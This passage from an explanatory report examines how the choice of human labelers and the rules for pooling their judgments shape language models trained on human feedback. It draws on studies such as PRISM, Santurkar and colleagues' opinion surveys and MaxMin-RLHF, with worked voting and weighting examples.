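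Orlikowski and colleagues describe a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who also trained language models with information about labelers and found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. That study used one dataset with only 600 training examples. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which people's values, or their own past ratings, predicted their judgments better than demographic labels did. In the toxicity experiments by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, the most successful profiles often included how important religion was to a person, their political affiliation or whether they were LGBTQ, and the first two are close to attitudes.

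A question about labelers' attitudes can be so similar to the labeling task that the answers don't explain the ratings. People who say they are easily offended will rate more comments as offensive, but this only restates the finding. Questions about something separate from the texts, such as a person's views on free speech, are more useful, though the answers will usually predict ratings less well.

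A developer would learn more about an individual candidate from a trial set of comparisons than from a demographic profile. The trial shows directly how the candidate judges responses, whereas labelers can misstate their age or politics on a form. But the developer would still have to ask labelers about their backgrounds to find out whether it had recruited anyone from a group that the chatbot regularly offends.

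## How the labeler pool affects the trained model

Groups of labelers usually differ only modestly in their judgments, and training on thousands of pooled comparisons probably blurs the differences further for most prompts. But when a pool is almost evenly divided, training can turn a small change in its makeup into a large change in the model.

### From a mixed pool to a model's answer

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem. Answer A is blunt and answer B is gentle. One group of labelers prefers A 90% of the time and another group prefers it 20% of the time. The developer pools their comparisons and fits one reward model. Because the Bradley-Terry formula ignores who made each judgment, the gap between the two scores depends only on p, the share of all comparisons that A wins:

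r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the first group makes 80% of the judgments, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the comparisons, and the gap is ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15. The gap falls to 0.20 if each group makes half the judgments, and to −0.08 if the first group makes only 40%.

As in the calculation about "delve", if training ran to its limit, it would multiply the starting model's odds of giving A by e^(gap / β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the odds of A after training are (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With β = 1, the model would choose A as often as the labelers did. With β = 0.1, the model's odds of choosing A would be the labelers' odds raised to the tenth power.

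| First group's share of the judgments | Comparisons won by A | Gap in scores | How often the model chooses A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | 0.1% |

When the first group's share falls from 50% to 40%, A's share of the comparisons drops by 7 percentage points, but the model's use of A drops by 57 points. When the group's share falls from 80% to 60%, A's share of the comparisons drops twice as much, but the model's use of A hardly changes. In the 60% row, the second group makes two-fifths of the judgments and strongly prefers B, but users get B less than 1% of the time.

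This can happen even if the developer recruits well. If the population is evenly divided between the two groups and the developer picks 40 people at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that 17 or fewer will come from the first group, which is few enough to put B ahead.

Real training is less extreme because developers stop well before this limit and reward models learn from many similar prompts rather than one pair. The starting model also matters. If it already gave A nine times as often as B, the trained model would still give A 80% of the time with the pool in the 40% row.

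### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and a few who did not give a country. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. An open model without safety filters wrote the responses. The researchers told the model to write some of them as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the raters saw a wide range of responses.

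The researchers paired higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones and used the pairs to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimization. To compare two groups, they trained one version of each model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored what the trained models wrote.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Average difference |
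|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |

The first two differences mean that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware. All three differences are statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than models trained on men's.

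Technical choices had larger effects in the same experiments. Training on every rating instead of only the majority rating changed toxicity by 0.084, though it also gave the models more training examples. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one changed it by 0.044. Models trained on the same ratings with two different algorithms differed in toxicity by 0.139, about four times the difference between models trained on men's and women's feedback.

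Conservative and Black raters gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White raters did, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. This can happen because preference training uses only the differences between responses, so the model learns nothing from a rater who gives every response top marks.

The lower scores may also reflect the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal raters. Occhipinti and colleagues found something similar in open models, whose ratings matched White people's better than Black people's. If this explains the lower scores, Black and conservative users might find the models trained on their own groups' feedback more aware. Ali and colleagues checked the scorer against two human experts, who agreed with it 85% of the time. But they checked only 50 responses,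 so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points, and two experts can't represent four groups. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a group's ratings changed the models, but it doesn't establish which group's ratings made them better.

Chance may also explain part of the effects. Only 138 of the raters were Black, and each rated five responses, so each side of the comparison with White raters had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Even if Black and White people judged identically, two samples of that size would typically differ by about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The differences appeared consistently across the seven models, but all seven were trained on the same ratings and would have picked up the same chance differences between raters. The researchers could have checked for this with a placebo test, dividing the raters at random, training models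 on each half and measuring how far the models differed, but they don't report one.

Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German feedback. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two countries on any of the five qualities. This is weak evidence that a developer could recruit in either country for such prompts, though the Germans read translations of English text. It provides little evidence about recruiting in the Philippines or Nigeria.

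### Whose survey answers the models match

Before running experiments of this kind, researchers compared finished models with the public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

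The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it falls the further apart they are on the scale of answers. If a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the model is one step away from the group on average, it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table gives scores averaged over all questions, for models with and without training on human feedback.

| Group of Americans | OpenAI, before feedback (davinci) | OpenAI, after feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21, before feedback (j1-grande) | AI21, after feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
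|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

The models without feedback were closest to moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic Americans, while OpenAI's models with feedback were closest to liberal, educated, high-income and non-religious ones. Text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci, a model without feedback, although people often summarize the change as human feedback making models liberal. Liberals became the closest group because the model's match with every other group in the table fell even more.

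The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For instance, it almost always approved of Joe Biden, while real Democrats and liberals are more divided. This fits the worked example, in which optimization turns a modest majority among labelers into an almost invariable answer. Santurkar and colleagues describe the model's answers as close to a caricature of the groups it resembled.

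The researchers consider AI21's model trained with human feedback similar to the models trained without it. Its match with very conservative people fell relative to its match with liberals, but only about half as much as OpenAI's (0.029 compared with 0.058), and the change by income was smaller still. The two companies both trained on human feedback but got rather different shifts. Both comparisons are rough, because the companies disclosed little about how they trained these models, and AI21's baseline, j1-grande, may itself have had some instruction training.

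Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's models match best resemble the labelers in the InstructGPT survey, many of whom were young graduates. In a footnote, they say they can't conclude that the labelers caused the match, since OpenAI has not disclosed the data or labelers behind its commercial models. Their caution is justified, because the survey did not cover politics, income or religion, and more of its respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. Most people in the Philippines and Bangladesh are religious, whereas the models best matched nonreligious Americans.

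The evidence that labelers' age affects the model is no stronger. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of Americans over 65, and Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of InstructGPT's labelers were that old. But the models trained without human feedback also matched older people poorly, so the lack of older labelers can't be the whole explanation.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested reward models, which are closer to the labelers' feedback in the training process. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to 493 of the survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning less than $30,000 a year also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

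The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but much less similar for levels of education (0.42), so the finding about less educated people is less certain than the one about poorer people.

These results are nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models trained with human feedback, and they resemble the results for models trained without it. It therefore seems unlikely that human feedback generally moves models toward the views of educated liberals. The method may also have affected the ranking. When a reward model gives several answers almost the same score, converting the scores to probabilities makes those answers almost equally likely. Such a model will match whichever group's answers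 are most evenly spread, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions.

Another drawback of multiple-choice questions is that they force a model to choose. In a conversation, the same model might set out several views or decline to take a side. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to ordinary use.

A good match with the whole population also doesn't guarantee a good match with the groups in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, one choosing an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is exactly right about the overall rate of 50%, but wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A developer that changed its labeler pool and looked only at the overall score could miss an error of this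 size.

### Other causes of the same shift

When a model changes, a developer can't tell from its new answers whether the labelers caused the change. In the poem example, a developer with an evenly divided pool gets a model that is blunt 88% of the time. Each of the changes below would lower this to 31%.

| What changes | Comparisons won by A | How often the model chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 88% |
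| The first group makes 40% of the judgments instead of 50% | 48% | 31% |
| New labeling instructions make both groups 7 points less likely to choose A | 48% | 31% |
| An AI system that always chooses B supplies 12.7% of the comparisons | 48% | 31% |
| Different pretraining text makes the starting model choose A 5.7% of the time instead of 50% | 55% | 31% |

An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell these cases apart. Access to the comparisons would let them confirm or rule out the last one, but to tell the others apart they would still need to know who or what made each judgment and under which instructions. The choice of prompts is another possible cause. If a developer collects most of its prompts about writing from professional editors, labelers may reasonably reward bluntness more often, and the reward model may then favor bluntness with schoolchildren too.

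Of these causes, pretraining has the best evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, but built them on different language models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

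The reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier pair of reward models from another developer, also trained on the same preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. Christian and colleagues found the same tendencies in the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training, including in versions that had only been through pretraining, so the preference data could not have created the difference.

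More preference data narrowed the gap between the two reward models. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed to be enough to remove most of the gap, and using a different preference dataset mattered little. However, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

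These experiments used small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and adjusted only a small part of each, which may have preserved their original tendencies. They also relied on one-word answers, which are far from normal chatbot use. But if the threshold is roughly right, many preference datasets are too small to override the tendencies a model learned in pretraining. For example, the four labeler pools in HelpSteer3-Preference produced only about 40,000 comparisons in total. A developer who recruits more varied labelers for a dataset of that size might see little change and wrongly conclude that the choice of labelers doesn't matter.

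Pretraining influences the result in a second way, because the final stage starts from a pretrained model and penalizes drifting from it. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue for keeping labelers' disagreements in preference data, but they too think that pretraining text probably has a stronger influence on a model's values. They cite other researchers for this and offer no measurements of their own.

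There is much less evidence about written rules. Chalkidis found that the developers in his survey all defined their aims as some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but often left unclear who had chosen these aims and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflict. If OpenAI and AI21 resolved such conflicts differently, their models could have shifted differently even with the same labelers.

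A developer could isolate the effect of the labelers by having two groups judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. It would then train copies of one starting model on each group's judgments and have people from both groups compare the resulting models without knowing which was which. To estimate how much the models would differ by chance, it would also train copies on judgments from randomly divided groups of labelers. If half of each group received one set of instructions and half another, the developer could also measure the effect of the instructions and see whether strict ones make the groups' judgments more alike. It could test the remaining causes by replacing one group with an AI system, or by repeating the experiment with another starting model or set of prompts.

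No study in this literature has fully isolated the labelers' effect on the trained model. Ali and colleagues kept the starting models and instructions the same and changed the raters, but each group rated a different random selection of responses, and an AI system scored the results. Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting model. Wang and colleagues compared generalists, scientists and engineers, but changed the labelers, prompts and instructions together. The surveys of finished models held none of these factors fixed, so they can show whom a model resembles but not why. None of these studies varied only the labeling instructions or written principles, although a developer could do this more cheaply than recruiting a new pool.

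### When AI systems give most of the feedback

Developers can use a language model as a judge to rank answers. They can also use a method that Chalkidis describes, in which they write down their objectives, prompt a model to answer in line with them, and then train the model to prefer this answer to one written without the objectives. A developer who relies on these methods may need only a few labelers, but the labelers' judgments can have a greater effect because the developer uses them to decide whether to trust the AI judge.

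Suppose an AI judge always prefers the blunt answer when the user is a poet. A developer checks it against a panel in which 80% of the judgments come from the group that likes bluntness. The judge agrees with the panel 76% of the time, slightly more often than InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other, so the developer approves it. If the judgments had been split evenly between the two groups, the judge would have agreed with the panel only 55% of the time, little better than chance. After approving the judge, the developer might use it to decide a million comparisons, and it would choose the blunt answer in every one.

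An overall agreement rate would probably hide the problem. If one item in 20 is of this kind, switching from the first panel to the second lowers the judge's overall agreement by about one percentage point. To notice the problem, the developer would have to calculate agreement separately for each group of labelers and each kind of prompt.

Telling an AI judge to answer on behalf of missing groups may not replace recruiting people from them. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious survey questions, describing each group to the model in three ways and keeping whichever worked best. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but none of the existing gaps in how well they matched different groups disappeared. Elle likewise found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models away from their social biases. The models Santurkar and colleagues tested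 are now very old, and current ones may follow such prompts better, but a developer would still need people from the group to check.

If an AI judge is a chatbot trained on human comparisons, some of the preferences of the labelers who made them will also affect its verdicts, along with what it learned in pretraining. A second developer who uses the judge to train another model then passes these preferences on, perhaps without knowing who the labelers were.

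People also still write the prompts, principles and rubrics that AI feedback depends on. A labeler who overlooks an insulting remark gets one comparison wrong, but if the person writing the principles overlooks that kind of remark, the AI judge may let it pass every time. A gap in a physician's rubric can have the same effect. When choosing people to write these documents, a developer has more reason to look for knowledge of what might offend or endanger different users than for speed in comparing answers.

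Checking an AI judge takes far less labor than collecting a full preference dataset. At WebGPT's pace, 1,000 comparisons take about 170 hours of work, less than a twentieth of the time that project's comparisons took. A developer who saves that much labor can pay more for each judgment and search longer for people the usual platforms don't reach.

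## Recruiting for representation and combining disagreement

A developer who wants labelers to represent a population has to choose the population, recruit people from it, and set a rule for combining their judgments when they disagree. The rule is easy to overlook, but a poor one can make the combined judgments unrepresentative even if the labelers are representative.

### Whom the labelers should represent

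Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They start from a system's stakeholders, the people it will affect. A developer can't ask all of them, so it needs a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same model. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make a system fairer, less likely to miss something important and easier for people to accept.

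The model's users are the obvious people to recruit, because they write the prompts and use the answers, and the developer can reach them inside the product. But current users may not include many of the people who need the product most. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most customers slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

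A country is a natural choice of population to represent when good answers depend on its laws and customs, and a census shows what a representative sample would look like. Representing the groups within it takes many more people, though. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender.

People who never use the model, such as a tenant who receives a landlord's AI-written letter, can also have a strong claim to be represented. They are hard to list and harder to recruit. Some, such as small children, would need somebody else to speak for them.

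Finally, a developer whose model is available almost everywhere might try to recruit labelers who represent the world. It could defensibly sample in proportion to population, which would draw about a third of its labelers from India and China, or give every region an equal share, which would make each person in a less populous region count for more.

A developer can also write its own standard instead of trying to represent anyone. Outsiders can read and criticize a published rule, and they know who is responsible for it. A rule can protect a minority that a sample would outvote, for example by requiring the college chatbot to mention grants. People's preferences are also not always a good guide to their interests. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, note that some people want chatbots that act human despite evidence of harm, and ask whether there are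 limits to what counts as "legitimate" feedback.

Somebody still has to write the standard and decide what happens when two principles conflict. Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen the principles for their first "constitution", a list that an AI system uses to judge answers, in "a fairly ad-hoc way". The case for a developer's own standard is strongest for rules against serious harm, where the developer would probably overrule a sample of people anyway, and weakest for tone and politics, where the developer has no special knowledge.

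### Hiring limits, samples and weights

In 2022, OpenAI gave legal reasons for not hiring InstructGPT's labelers by demographic group, and other developers probably face similar limits. Discrimination laws often bar companies from rejecting workers because of ethnicity or sex, and wanting a varied team may not exempt a developer.

Academic researchers often recruit raters by demographic group, which OpenAI said it could not do. Ali and colleagues sought a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and political views among their paid raters. Those raters took part in a study approved by a university review board, and each rated only five answers, while OpenAI's contractors did continuing work. Whether a developer can legally recruit this way probably depends on the country and the contract, and calling workers "participants" may not make it legal. A developer can more safely remove requirements that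 exclude people for no good reason, and advertise in more places.

Samples also differ in how researchers recruit participants. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In a quota sample, researchers set the number of people from each group and take whoever is available, so a quota of non-graduates filled from a crowd platform includes only those who join such platforms. A voluntary panel is open to anyone, and people with strong opinions or free time are more likely to volunteer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from politics, such as selecting citizens' assemblies to mirror a population, electing representatives or letting voters delegate their votes.

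Random selection is fair but can easily miss small groups. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the chance that a random pool of n people contains none of its members is

P(nobody from the group) = (1 − s)ⁿ

If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random pool of 40 people has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of including none of its members. The developer would need a random sample of 149 people to have a 95% chance of including even one member, and one person is a poor guide to what a group thinks. A random sample would need 1,250 people to include 25 members on average, while a quota could recruit those 25 directly.

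A developer whose pool is already unbalanced can give some people's judgments more weight. Xu and colleagues recommend this correction, which survey researchers call post-stratification, along with defining the target population first and setting quotas. Suppose a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and the target population is 40% graduates. Each graduate gets a weight of 40/80, or 0.5, and each non-graduate gets 60/20, or 3. The cost of doing this is

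effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the effective sample is 10,000/200, or 50. The developer has paid 100 people but gets about the same precision as 50 people recruited in the right proportions would give. The loss grows quickly as the pool moves further from the target proportions. Seventeen of the 19 people who answered InstructGPT's survey had a degree. If those 19 had been the whole pool, weighting to the same target would have given the two non-graduates 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample would have been about five.

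Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the 20 non-graduates are all young and online all day, tripling the weight of their judgments moves the result closer to the views of young people who are online all day.

### What PRISM found about the choice of sample

PRISM is the most detailed public attempt to link chatbot feedback to the people who gave it. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. For the UK and the US, they matched samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Each of these samples had at least 300 places, because a smaller one would have had no statistical guarantee of being representative. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample was still disproportionately White, Western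 and educated.

Participants first described their background and values. They then had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants were given no rules about what makes an answer good, so they weren't trying to match a developer's opinion.

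The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, one of Meta's Llama models was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr did very well in controversial conversations but not in those with no set topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

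Kirk and colleagues then tested letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 10 to 100 people from the US sample, found the model that each group rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. Larger groups tended to choose better models for the population, and groups of men chose worse ones than groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 White people chose models that were better for the population on average than those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but worse for non-White people.

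No choice of participants would have revealed a model that most people wanted, because even the most popular one would be an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random (chance would give 25%). These models are long out of date, but better ones won't necessarily remove disagreement about how to discuss abortion or religion.

### Asking the public about rules and answers

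Some developers have asked the public about principles instead of individual answers. In its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic used public input to help determine the principles for training a model. In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Such consultations can reach people who would never spend hours comparing answers, and changing one rule can affect every conversation it covers.

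PRISM gives some reason to doubt that principles are enough. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, so a consultation would find wide agreement on them. But these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused the mismatch. Still, people who agree that a chatbot should be helpful may disagree about which of two replies is more helpful, and a developer can learn this only by showing them replies.

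Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Some people who join a representative pool may therefore not want the model to reflect their values.

If both answers in a comparison have the same outlook, a labeler who prefers a different one can't express that, however carefully the developer recruited her. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, the study behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. The study therefore proposed ways to sample more varied answers.

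### How a standard reward model combines votes

Even when a developer has good answers and a good sample, the result depends on the rule for combining judgments. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The majorities go in a circle even though each person's ranking is consistent, and three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

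| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then hold a vote between the other two | A |
| Ranked pairs | When majorities go in a circle, ignore the narrowest one | B |
| Borda count | Give two points for each first place and one for each second place | C |

Standard reward models behave like the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for labelers who want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. When the Bradley-Terry loss is as small as possible, the following holds for every answer y:

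average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z

where z is another answer drawn at random. The right-hand side is a form of the Borda count. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. In the example, C wins 54% of its comparisons on average, B wins 52% and A wins 43%, so the reward model ranks them C, B, A.

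The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, which limits the scores they can give. Halpern and colleagues describe another proof that this limit can make some simple reward models rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeler agrees on which is better.

The Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be what a developer wants from a general assistant, though critics say it rewards blandness. Less desirably, the winner can depend on which other answers are in the comparison. If the developer adds a paraphrase of C that people consider exactly as good, B moves into first place, because most people prefer B to C and B now gets points for beating both versions. This matters because language models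 often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as resemblance.

People who understand the rule can also exploit it. A labeler who wants C to lose could rank it last even if it is her second choice. Conitzer and colleagues show the same problem with average ratings. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. If the third person gives it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to her honest rating. The median would stay at 6 whatever rating she gave. Hired labelers may have little reason to do this, but people who join a public consultation because they care about the outcome have more reason to.

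A developer can also use a mix of answers instead of picking one winner. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a mix that no other mix would beat on average. For the 23 people above, this means giving B 64% of the time, A 27%, and C, the Borda winner, 9%.

### Rules that help or hurt a minority

How much a diverse pool of labelers changes the model depends heavily on the rule for combining their ratings. Suppose 20% of the labelers for the college chatbot come from low-income families, the same share as among applicants. These labelers give 9 out of 10 to an answer that mentions grants and 2 to one that doesn't. The other labelers give the same two answers 6 and 7, respectively.

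| Rule | Does the chatbot mention grants? |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No |
| Every comparison kept, one reward model | Usually no |
| Average rating | Yes (6.6 compared with 6.0) |
| Jury with a low-income majority | Yes |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Yes |
| Separate models | Yes, for low-income students |

If a developer takes a majority vote of the whole pool, the label is the same whether low-income students make up 0% or 49% of the labelers, so the money spent recruiting them doesn't change the labels. In practice, a developer usually collects only a few judgments of each pair of responses, and under majority voting, collecting more reduces a minority's influence. A 20% group whose members all disagree with everyone else will decide about 20% of comparisons when one person judges each pair, 10% with a majority of three, and 6% with a majority of five.

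Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects take a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The vote ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, regardless of the margin. A, B and C above each win one contest, so the reward model would learn no preference among them.

Keeping every comparison preserves the minority's share in the data, but the answer without grants still wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Further training can then lead the model to give that answer almost every time, as with the blunt and gentle answers about a poem.

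Averaging ratings takes account of how much people care. Here, mentioning grants gets the higher average once low-income students make up more than one-eighth of the pool. But one person's 9 may be another's 7, and averaging gives extra influence to people who use the ends of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

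Ali and colleagues compared several of these rules by training models on the same people's toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging lowered it by 0.229, a majority vote by 0.158, one randomly chosen rating by 0.146, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the unanimous data was probably too small to teach the models much. However, averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per answer, which suggests that the amount of data does not fully explain the results. The experiment did not test whether raters in the minority liked the resulting models better.

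In jury learning, a method that Gordon and others published in 2022, a model predicts how individual labelers would judge a text, and the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. The developer of the college chatbot could specify seven low-income jurors out of 12. This makes the choice of jurors explicit, and the developer can change the jury without collecting new data. But predictions based only on group labels are weak, so the predicted vote of a juror from a group that the developer hardly recruited may be little more than a guess.

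*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. It groups labelers by how they judge, without using demographic data. The method fits several reward models, assigns each labeler to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. During the final training, it checks which group's reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

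They also tested what happens to a minority under a single reward model, using GPT-4 to imitate two groups of labelers with different tastes:

| Size of majority compared with minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

With twice as many people in the majority as in the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. In one test of finished models, the minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained with a single reward on the 10-to-1 data. That test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, but two other pairs of simulated groups gave similar results. Real groups overlap far more than these simulated ones, so they would be harder to separate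 and the method would probably help less.

The method also takes a lot of computation and can be unstable in training, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation. A deeper difficulty is that a developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale to tell which group is worst off, and the groups' comparisons don't show how to do that. A small group with extreme demands might also always count as the worst off and end up steering the model.

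Training separate models for different groups avoids some of these conflicts. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group splitting up because it can't agree on a restaurant. A developer could train one model per country, or collect feedback first and then train one for each group of people with similar answers. Separate models may divide people unnecessarily, and they don't work when everyone has to use the same system, such as one that a government adopts for all its citizens.

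A single model can also handle disagreement in its answers. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways to do this, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. The model could set out the main positions, argue from a perspective that the user specifies, or give each position as often as people hold it. The last option suits a model that simulates a survey better than one that gives advice, because if 20% of people want to keep the streets as they are, one user in five would get that answer regardless of what they needed.

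### Cost, privacy and safety rules

Representative feedback can be inexpensive. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 participants cost about £15,750 before fees. They collected more than 68,000 ratings, at about 23 pence each. Answers were limited to about 50 words, and participants didn't have to check facts. Having a representative sample judge long technical answers would cost more, and the ratings would be less useful because most participants couldn't judge the answers.

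Privacy is harder to protect when a developer wants to weight judgments or check whether a group is being outvoted, because each judgment has to be linked to a person's background. The anonymous surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic did not allow this. PRISM replaced names with codes and prohibited users of the data from identifying participants. But it records age, religion, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth alongside conversations about abortion and family life, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain.

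Halpern and colleagues explain that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the mix of preferences in a pool, while one is not. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by attaching a code number to each person's judgments, without collecting demographic data such as religion.

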